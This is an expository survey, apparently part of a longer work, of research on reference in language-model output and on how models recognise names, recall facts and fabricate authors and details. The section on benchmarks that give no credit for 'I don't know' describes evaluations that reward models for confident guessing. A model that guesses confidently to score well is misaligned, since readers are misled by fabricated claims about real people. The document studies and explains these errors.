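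A third possibility is that the user who sets the game intends the new name to stand for whoever best fits the description. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a process that feeds random strings of words to the model. One day the string happens to be the prompt for the guessing game, and the model gives the same answer about Marion Starlight. No user intended anything, yet they still judge that the name refers to Robespierre. The test depends on this judgement, which not everyone will share. They also hold that a meaningful-looking sentence from a unigram model is a meaningless accident, and the prompt in this example is the same kind of accident.

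The remaining possible source of meaning is the reader. Cappelen and Dever defend an account on which a machine's words can be meaningful because of how readers would understand them. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply for anyone who thinks that models have no minds. But they worry that marks made by the wind in sand can be just as intelligible to a reader as a sentence that a person wrote, yet mean nothing. A reader-centred account would have to explain this difference without appealing to anything in the producer's mind. Sita's remark about the bat is also awkward for the account, since her listeners' interpretation did not determine what she said. Baggio and Murphy fear that if readers supply all the meaning, only a contest between interpretations can settle whether a machine's sentence is true.

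Someone who accepts none of these replies can deny that the new names refer while accepting derivative reference everywhere else. Lederman and Mahowald allow this, but they consider it a drawback, because the sentences about Marion Starlight look meaningful.

Their preferred answer is to give up the assumption that models have no intentions. On *interpretationism*, a view they associate with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground would, because it is no more complicated and predicts better. But when a person buys a cup of coffee, an explanation in terms of cells would be enormously complex, while "she wanted coffee" is simple and predicts much else she would do. Similarly,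 supposing that a model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains its answer and predicts how it would reply to further questions about Starlight. So if interpretationism is true, success at these tasks is evidence that models have intentions.

Interpretationism is controversial, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that anyone who gives it some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. They add that this would not imply superhuman intelligence, since rabbits and spiders also have such states. The evidence also depends on the assumption that models can reliably do what the two cases describe.

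### False sentences about real people

This disagreement matters less for ordinary names like "Peano" and "Obama". If Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, or Lederman and Mahowald are broadly right, such a name in a model's output can refer to its usual bearer. If Baggio and Murphy are right, a sentence containing the name can at least be about that person. In either case, the sentence may still be false.

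A name can inherit its reference and still appear in a false sentence, as many of the examples that philosophers use to argue for inheritance show. Luke's message credits Peano with a proof he didn't give. Koch imagines a woman called Martha who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States, and who can then repeat the falsehood about him. The name-swapping program gives Obama's birth year as 1564. Each sentence can be false about the person named only if the name refers to him. Kripke's argument against descriptions would fail if a causal chain could pass on a name only along with true information.

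Even if "Dr Vasquez" in a model's output refers to a real sleep researcher, the claim about naps still needs its own source, such as the paper in which she reported the finding.

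## How a model recognises a name and recalls facts about it

When a language model continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it must retrieve the fact from its weights. This retrieval is called *recall*, and researchers have partly worked out how it happens. *Recognition* is telling a familiar name from an unfamiliar one. Researchers have found signs in the activations that distinguish names like "Michael Jordan" from names about which the model can retrieve nothing, such as the invented "Michael Batkin". Recall and recognition are easy to confuse, but a model can recognise a name while recalling very little that is true about the person.

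### From a name to a fact

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer has a vector of activations for each token in the text, and each layer adds two things to that vector. *Attention* brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. A small network called a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, then works on what the vector already contains. If *h*ᵢ(*l*) is the vector for token *i* after layer *l*, then

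*h*ᵢ(*l*) = *h*ᵢ(*l* − 1) + *a*ᵢ(*l*) + *m*ᵢ(*l*),

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of the MLP. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*.

In an ordinary language model, the vector at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "Michael" could therefore refer to Jordan or Jackson, and "Jordan" alone could mean the country. In the early layers, attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the full name first becomes available. The MLPs of the early and middle layers then add attributes that training has associated with the name, such as basketball and Chicago. The vector at "Jordan" can't depend on the words that follow, so it has to hold many attributes at once. In later layers, attention moves the relevant attribute to the last word of the prompt,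 where the model predicts the next token.

This account took shape in 2022 and 2023, mainly through work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on where models store facts, and by Mor Geva and colleagues on how attention extracts them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar pathway in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They also examined which words particular *attention heads*, the separate units in an attention layer, promote when they read from a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in the smaller model promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two teams he has played for, but also "Niagara". For the German city of Detmold, the same head promoted "Westfalen", the region the city is in, but also "Volkswagen", whose headquarters are in Wolfsburg. These associations vary in quality, and they come with no indication of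 which documents they came from.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* to find out which parts of a network matter for recalling a fact. The method compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

1. In the *clean run*, researchers give the model the prompt, save its activations and note the probability of the right answer, here "basketball".
2. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the vectors for the name's tokens before the first layer. The network no longer has usable information about whom the sentence concerns, and the probability of "basketball" falls.
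3. In the *restored run*, they add the noise again but reset one vector, such as the one at "Jordan" after the sixth layer, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If restoring that one vector brings "basketball" back, the vector carried information the answer needed. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measure the recovery as a percentage:

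recovery = 100 × (*P*restored − *P*corrupted) / (*P*clean − *P*corrupted)

Suppose that the probability of "basketball" is 80% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run. The restoration then recovers 45 of the 75 percentage points lost, or 60%. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where the information is at each stage. A single MLP contributes so little that researchers usually measure the MLPs' share by restoring several neighbouring layers together.

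Meng and colleagues found that recovery was high at the last token of the name, in the early and middle layers, and that the MLPs accounted for most of it. But the last token might stand out only because ordinary models process text from left to right, so no earlier token has access to the whole name. Park and Jo traced recall in two ordinary models and two *masked diffusion models*, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In a diffusion model every token can draw on every other, so the whole name is available at each of its tokens. Park and Jo found the same site in all four models. One of the diffusion models, Dream, started from the weights of an ordinary model and may have inherited the pattern, but the other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch.

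The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared only facts to which both kinds of model gave similar probabilities. Recall therefore seems to be less concentrated in the diffusion models, although its main location is the same.

Researchers can also test the location by changing the weights there. One can think of an MLP as a lookup table in which a *key* vector **k** retrieves a *value* vector **v**. If **W** is a matrix of the MLP's weights, then **Wk** = **v**. The key comes from the last token of the name, and the value encodes something about the person or thing named. To change a model's answer for Lionel Messi's club from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami, researchers compute a change **Δ** such that (**W** + **Δ**)**k** produces a value for Inter Miami. Park and Jo made 500 such edits at once. Across different generation settings, LLaDA gave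 the new answer 82 to 86% of the time and Dream 93 to 95%. However, the best layers for editing overlapped only partly with those found by causal tracing, and edits at the first token of the name also worked well. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored exactly where the researchers changed the weights.

Restoring one component at a time can also miss components that do little individually but a great deal together. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on two attention heads or two MLP layers of GPT2-small and found that the joint effect often differed from the sum of the separate effects. Testing every combination is impractical, because the 76,800 MLP neurons in the largest GPT-2 model form nearly three billion pairs. Yan and colleagues instead let each component be partly switched on and search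 gradually for the best settings, pushing them towards fully on or off. Their experiments mostly use models of about GPT-2's size, and their clearest examples of joint effects concern gender and occupations rather than facts about named people. Even so, their results are a good reason not to treat a component with low recovery as irrelevant.

Causal tracing removes information from an already trained model, unlike the counterfactual test, which removes documents from the training data. The recovery formula also doesn't require the answer to be true. If a model gives a high probability to "incompleteness" after "Peano proved", one could trace this false answer in the same way and might find it in the same layers.

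### Features for known and unknown names

The recall pathway explains how a model answers when it has a fact to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues wanted to know what is different when it has none. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector **x**,

**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**,

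where each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, each *a* measures how strongly that direction is present, and **b** is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing **x** accurately while keeping nearly all the *a*'s at zero. The resulting directions, or *features*, often respond to one recognisable thing.

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete sentences about them. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. The unknown entities also come from Wikidata, so they are not fabricated.

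They then looked at the last token of each name and counted how often each feature was active. A feature's score for known entities was

*s* = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active),

and its score for unknown entities was the reverse. A feature that responds to famous films but not to famous cities would be of limited use, so they ranked features by their *lowest* score across the four types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random text. The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and also to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", so a small alteration to a famous name can be enough to activate it.

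Such a feature might only reflect how predictable the words are, because the last word of a famous title is easier to guess than that of an obscure one. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features and the predictability of the token. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. These differences are in the expected direction, but the features are far from reliable detectors. Some of the known-entity activations may have occurred because the titles appeared in the training data anyway.

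To find out whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues *steered* the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which means that they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model was running:

**x** ← **x** + α**d**

The number α sets the strength. They mostly used values between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the one it was added to.

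Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many of which it had previously answered by inventing something. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined, but over all 100 questions it reduced refusals only slightly. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all.

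The features also seem to affect recall. In the smaller Gemma model, the heads that extract attributes attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the unknown-entity feature lowered this attention even when the name was famous, and adding the known-entity feature raised it. Ferrando and colleagues compared these changes with those from ten random features. The known-entity feature raised average attention significantly more than each of the ten did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them did in Llama. The top unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten did in the smaller Gemma model and all ten did in Llama. In the larger Gemma model it outperformed only one, though the second-best unknown-entity feature outperformed nine. So recognition may partly control whether the network extracts information from the name, although the strength of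 the evidence varies across models.

### Whether the model relies on these features

Pushing a feature to an extreme can change a model's behaviour even if the model normally makes little use of it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this for the two Gemma features and confirmed the original observations. Each feature separated known from unknown entities, but imperfectly. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%.

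They then set the unknown-entity feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts. This raised the rate of declining by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting the feature to the extreme value that steering produces, at the same token, raised the rate by 12 points.

In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The smaller Gemma model declined the questions about unknown entities about 28 percentage points more often. To see how much of this gap the feature explains, they copied the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one ("installing") and measured how much of the gap appeared. They also copied it the other way ("removing") and measured how much of the gap went away. They repeated both tests in both Gemma and Llama with a broader direction, the difference between the average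 activations for known and unknown entities.

| What Che and Li copied | Share of the gap from installing | Share of the gap from removing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma's known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma's average known–unknown direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama's average known–unknown direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects for the individual features was clearly different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects, but the two models showed opposite patterns. Removing the direction had a large effect in Gemma and almost none in Llama, where installing it reproduced nearly the whole gap. Che and Li suggest that other parts of the network may compensate when one part changes, which would make the effect of removal look too small.

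They tested Gemma on pairs of names for the same thing, one common and one rare. For example, it answers questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately when the question uses that title instead of the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Copying the entire activation vector from the common name's last token to the rare name's last token recovered nearly all of this improvement, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. So the information that helps the model answer seems to be at the name's last token, as causal tracing suggests, but very little of it is in the feature that marks the name as known.

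Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found that signs of recognition are poor tools for controlling a model's answers. In the chat version of the same Gemma model, a simple classifier perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about fake ones such as "Norlandia". Yet adding the average difference between the two groups to the activations made the model fabricate more answers, and amplifying another autoencoder feature up to fifty times left refusals unchanged. The fake entities all had clearly invented names, which made them easier to detect, but the steering failures don't depend on how hard detection was. Together with Che and Li's results, these failures suggest that Ferrando and colleagues found good indicators of recognition and a strong way to induce refusals, but probably not the main mechanism by which the model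 decides whether to answer.

### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic proposed a more complete mechanism for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features, and used it to draw an *attribution graph* for each prompt. The graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to the output. Since the substitute only approximates Haiku, each graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by suppressing or activating groups of features in Haiku itself.

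One of their examples shows why a true statement may have no single source. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", though there is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output became "Sacramento". A model could combine two facts about a researcher in the same way and write a true sentence about her that appears in no training document.

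Haiku answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin. The graphs suggest that refusal is the default rather than a reaction to an unfamiliar name. Questions of this kind activate features that promote a "can't answer" response. Jordan's name also activates "known answer" features, which suppress that default, so Haiku answers. Batkin's name does not activate them, so the default stays in place. When the researchers activated the known-answer features artificially, Haiku answered that Batkin plays chess.

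The same mechanism could explain some false statements about real people. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. It then produced a title that fits his field.

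Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these are selected cases. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take Haiku's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a head attends more to a familiar name than to an unfamiliar one.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a related informal test in Gemma 2 2B. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% after Jordan's name, while its top prediction for Batkin was "golf", at 12.1%. According to another copy of the post, adding Jordan's features to Batkin's name at double strength raised "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. The test examines how facts become attached to a name and doesn't show whether Gemma has a default refusal.

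Many models evidently have no effective default of this kind. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four versions of the Polish language model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, about famous, obscure and made-up athletes. Of 2,520 answers, two were refusals and one was hedged, although two-thirds of the questions concerned people who were obscure or did not exist. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that, in a panel of models asked to identify people and projects, some often answered that they did not know a name, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. Whether a model declines to answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it has any internal sign that the name is unfamiliar.

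Bielik did have such signs. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activations were before the model wrote anything, and this separated famous names from made-up ones almost perfectly in all four versions. The missing refusals must therefore have a cause other than a failure of recognition, and post-training is a plausible one. Google trained Gemma 2's chat models on examples of refusals to reduce fabrication, and Ferrando and colleagues think this training used recognition features the base model already had.

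### What follows when a model recognises a name

If a model shows signs of recognising a name, the name probably appeared in its training data. This is useful evidence for the word link, but it isn't conclusive, because the new songs also activated Gemma's known-entity feature. A lack of recognition is even weaker evidence against the link, because a name can appear in a few training documents without the model being able to recall anything about its bearer.

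A model's recognition of a name does not show that the person exists. Brzezinka's measure separated famous people from obscure real people just as well as it separated them from made-up ones, so it tracks familiarity. The name of the forged diarist Jacob Horn could presumably be very familiar to a model if thousands of documents had repeated his story.

Recognition is even weaker evidence that a particular claim is correct. Ferrando and colleagues count a film as known if the model gets two attributes right, and they collected six kinds of attribute for films, including the director, release date and cast. A model could be wrong about the other four and the film would still count as known.

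Brzezinka's results show that a model can recognise a name without recalling facts about it accurately. Each version of Bielik wrote five one-sentence answers for each of 42 famous athletes, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Recognition was already close to perfect in the smallest version, but it had no athletes for whom all five answers passed. The larger versions had 2, 10 and 19, in order of size. Small versions often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The judging was harsh, and some answers failed because a length limit had cut them off. Even under a more lenient standard that tolerated omissions, the numbers for the four versions were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

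Separate signs may show whether a particular answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another Gemma chat model that tended to differ between correct and incorrect answers, but it was much less reliable than the best measures of name familiarity. Classifiers trained to flag fabrications from activations face the same difficulty.

Even a perfect account of recognition and recall would not identify the documents a model learned a fact from. If one model learned Jordan's sport from newspaper reports and another learned it from trading card captions, causal tracing could point to the same layers in both, and the same kinds of feature could respond to his name. Identifying the source documents requires looking at the training data or estimating what the model would have written without those documents.

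## Why little-mentioned people and papers get fabricated names

Thousands of documents mention which sport Michael Jordan played. A typical scientist appears in far fewer, and many papers have been cited at most twice. When someone asks a model who wrote an obscure paper, it often gives names anyway. A statistical argument explains why pretraining leads to fabricated names even if all the training data is true. A large study of paper authorship has since measured how much these errors decline as a paper becomes better known.

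### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already argued, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that such errors should be expected. (*Hallucination* is the usual term for a plausible falsehood in a model's output.) Their argument concerns *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can do sums it has never seen, but it can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. If his birthday isn't in the training data, the model can only guess.

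We can estimate how often this will happen from the training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contain 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of these are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest don't include that person's birthday. So the next birthday in text of the same kind should have about a 20% chance of being new to the model. Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*.

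Kalai and Vempala's original result left out questions and the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both. They define the *singleton rate* as

*sr* = (number of questions that the training data answer exactly once) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of training examples. They then prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any method of training on these examples produces a model for which

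error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

In the example, *sr* is 2,000/10,000, or 20%, the figure people usually quote for the bound. But with so few examples, the √*N* term is about 90%, so the inequality guarantees nothing. If the singleton rate were also 20% among 100 million examples, the two corrections would be about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model would have to be wrong at least 18% of the time. With large training sets, such a model's error rate therefore can't be much below the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

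A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, δ measures a weaker form of calibration. The model gives some responses a probability above 1/*w*, and δ is the difference between how often those responses, taken together, occur in the training text and how often the model produces them. Pretraining tends to make this difference small, because a model that produced these responses too often or too rarely could predict the training text better by lowering or raising all their probabilities together.

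A calibrated model therefore can't limit its answers to people whose birthdays appeared in its training data. If a fifth of the questions concern birthdays missing from that data, and text of this kind normally gives a date, the model will normally give a date for those too, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues derive the bound from a more general relation between a model's errors in writing statements and its errors in classifying them as true or false. Any language model can be used as a classifier if we accept the statements to which it gives a probability above a threshold and reject the rest. When the test statements are an equal mix of true statements and random errors, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in classifying, apart from small corrections. No classifier can separate true birthdays from false ones without information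 about them, so a model that lacks this information will make mistakes when it writes about those birthdays.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, that each fact has only one wording, and that every possible answer was equally likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that false training data and varied wording would probably make the errors more common. The assumption of equally likely answers fits dates better than names, because a paper on Polish property law probably has a Polish author, though that still leaves thousands of candidates. Kalai and Vempala have versions of their result with weaker assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of these becomes vacuous when the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

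In experiments, the relation holds only roughly. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, examined how once-seen facts, miscalibration and errors vary together. They reported only the qualitative pattern because the exact coefficients changed so much with the type of model, its size and the data. Counting the once-seen facts in a real training set therefore won't give a reliable error rate.

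### Ways around the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and declines all others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this research for general readers, therefore calls the belief that hallucinations are inevitable a misconception. The theorem implies only that a model that avoids these errors must be badly calibrated, as measured by δ. However, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) argue in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

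Post-training can reduce a model's calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their result, since post-training also made the model hallucinate less.

But post-training can also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 95% sure of an author's name can then expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, while one that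 is 80% sure can expect to lose a point and should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame both next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests for unwarranted guessing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*.

Another remedy is to let the model search a database. Kalai and Vempala think this can help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data, because a model may fail to retain what it was trained on. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing.

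### Who wrote 9,108 papers

Kalai and Vempala make an exception for publications. Authors and institutions advertise their papers, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Few papers should therefore appear only once in the training data, and the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent references. If they still do, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

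Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, measured how accurately models name a paper's authors. They drew about ten million records at random from a public database and kept the 1.92 million that were journal or conference papers with English titles and at most 20 authors. They then took up to 100 papers from each combination of eight scientific fields and 13 citation ranges, which gave a sample of 9,108 papers, none later than 2019. By design, the sample heavily over-represents highly cited papers. Papers with 0–2 citations make up about 9% of the sample but 37% of the 1.92 million, so the sample's average error rates understate the error rate for a typical paper.

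The models' developers had not disclosed their training data, so Zhong and colleagues used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appeared in that data. One of their two checks, on 6,048 papers, counted Google results for each paper's title and authors. The number of results rose with citations, but only after they removed the top fifth of values in each citation range. One paper with no citations, "Is this tragic or comic", had 49 million results. After the removal, the average was about three results in every range up to 128 citations, and it reached 282 only for papers with more than 4,096.

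They also searched two public collections of training text for each title together with its first author. In the larger collection, the average number of matches rose from 0.02 for papers with 0–2 citations to 661 for the most cited. But the search was very sensitive to formatting, and capitalising every word of the title reduced the 661 to 18. Citation count is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a paper is obscure or famous, but these checks are much weaker evidence that a paper with 30 citations appears more often in training data than one with three.

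Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for only a list of authors. The models had no access to search. A name counted as correct if the surname and first initial matched, so a model that wrote Elena Vasquez instead of Ernesto Vasquez would have received full credit.

The main measure of error is the *Jaccard distance* between the two lists. If *M* is the number of names in both lists, *H* the number of wrong names in the model's list and *U* the number of true authors it left out, then

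error = (*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*).

Suppose Rossi, Chen and Okafor wrote a paper and the model lists Rossi, Chen, Patel and Novak. Two names match, two are wrong and one is missing, so the error is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2 + 1), or 0.6. A perfect list scores 0, and a list with no correct names scores 1.

For papers with 0–2 citations, the average error was above 0.98 in all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Error fell as citations rose in every field and every model, most strongly in computer science and least in materials science. The share of listed names that were wrong, which excludes omissions, also fell, from 98% in the lowest citation range to 24% in the highest, averaged over the three models.

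More-cited papers might differ in other ways, so Zhong and colleagues fitted a regression that also included the number of authors, title length, year and field. Each doubling of citations reduced the odds of error by 34–36%. For example, a 35% reduction takes the odds from nine to one down to about 5.9 to one, which lowers the error rate from 90% to about 85%. It takes many doublings to get from near-certain failure to fairly reliable recall.

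The models seem to have learned what a typical author list looks like in each field, and to produce one whether or not they can recall the paper's actual authors. For single-author papers, they listed 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. Among these papers, the average was 3.1 names in medicine, where large teams are common, and 2.1 in mathematics. Judging by surnames, the wrong names also had roughly the same mix of national and ethnic origins as authors in the full collection.

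The 98% error rate counts a name as wrong whether it is invented or belongs to a real researcher who did not write the paper, so fewer than 98% of the names may be invented. As with Elena Vasquez, finding a name in a directory wouldn't show which of the two it is.

The models also could not decline to answer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot allowed to say "I don't know" might give far fewer wrong names, but they did not measure the difference. Finally, all three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may recall more. Improvement is hardest to predict for rarely cited papers, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on famous papers but barely better on obscure ones.

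### How far prevalence explains the errors

The once-seen bound cannot explain most of these failures. Across the three models, 94% of the listed names were wrong for papers with 17–32 citations. Each of these papers is cited by at least 17 others, and may also appear in the CVs and indexes that Kalai and Vempala mention. Not all of these sources will be in the training data, but it is hard to believe that most of the papers appeared there once or never. A fact apparently has to appear many times before a model can reliably produce it on request.

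Other research cited by Zhong and colleagues supports this. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a factual question better when more pretraining documents are relevant to it, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that models memorise a passage better the more often it is repeated.

It is less certain that prevalence itself causes models to get authorship right. Highly cited papers often have well-known authors, who also appear in many documents unrelated to the paper. A model could then do better on these papers by guessing well-known people in the field. Training copies of a model on different numbers of documents about the same paper, a version of the counterfactual test, could separate these explanations. Zhong and colleagues had no access to the training of the models they studied, so they could not run this test on them.

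### Picking the authors from a list

A model might fail to name a paper's authors because it has stored nothing about them, or because it can't retrieve what it has stored. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same 9,108 papers with multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four author lists of equal length, one of them correct. Since guessing would get a quarter right, they rescaled the accuracy *a* to (*a* − 0.25)/0.75, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

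For papers with 0–2 citations, GPT-4o scored 0.79, which corresponds to 84% correct answers, but only 0.01 when it had to produce the names itself. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the errors mostly come from failures of retrieval rather than a complete lack of knowledge.

This conclusion is less secure because Zhong and colleagues made the three incorrect lists by shuffling together individual names from the same field. Real co-authors often work in the same country or laboratory, so one could often spot the real team without having seen the paper. Titles can also help, for instance when they mention a particular country.

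They therefore repeated the test with harder alternatives. In one version, each incorrect list was the true list with one name replaced by another from the same field. In the other, they kept the first author and replaced one co-author with someone who had worked with the first author on a different paper. For single-author papers, the alternatives were three of that person's collaborators. The table shows the results for some citation ranges. The unaided recall column gives one minus the error, as scored by GPT-4o itself, so it differs slightly from the figures above.

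| Citations | Unaided recall | Shuffled names | One name from the same field | One real collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 33–64 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Over 4,096 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The score for the least-cited papers fell by a third, to 0.53, with real collaborators, so the original test probably did reward picking out a plausible team. But 0.53 is still far above guessing.

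But the harder tests may introduce their own clue. Suppose the true authors are Rossi, Chen and Okafor, and the alternatives are Rossi, Chen and Patel; Rossi, Novak and Okafor; and Silva, Chen and Okafor. Each incorrect list contains one name that appears in no other list, and the correct list contains none. Anyone who noticed this could choose correctly without reading the title. The clue appears whenever the alternatives don't all replace the same author, so two-author papers in the collaborator test, where only one author can change, don't have it.

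Nobody knows whether GPT-4o used this clue. The clue can't fully explain the score in the collaborator test, which rises steadily with citations, because it should be about equally useful for obscure and famous papers with the same number of authors. Familiarity evidently contributes something, but it may be familiarity with the people, such as having learned that Rossi and Chen often publish together, rather than a record of who wrote this particular paper.

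Two tests would help separate these possibilities. The first would use complete author lists from other papers in the same field as the wrong options, so that every option is a real team. The second would show the four options without the title and measure how often the model still chooses correctly. Zhong and colleagues report neither test. Their results make it likely that GPT-4o has stored some information about many obscure papers, but the 79% figure is not a good estimate of how often it has stored their authors' names.

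### Signs of prevalence before the answer

GPT-4o's activations are not public, so Zhong and colleagues used two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They trained a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any names. On papers left out of the training, the predictions accounted for 61.5% of the variation in the logarithm for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral (as measured by *R*²).

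The activations seem to reflect familiarity with particular papers rather than just popular topics, much as the recognition features in Gemma respond to familiar names. The wording of the title alone gave an *R*² of only 0.13, and the field, year, number of authors and title length together gave 0.039. When Zhong and colleagues removed everything that the title's wording could predict, the activations still gave 0.520 and 0.483. They also did nearly as well within single fields.

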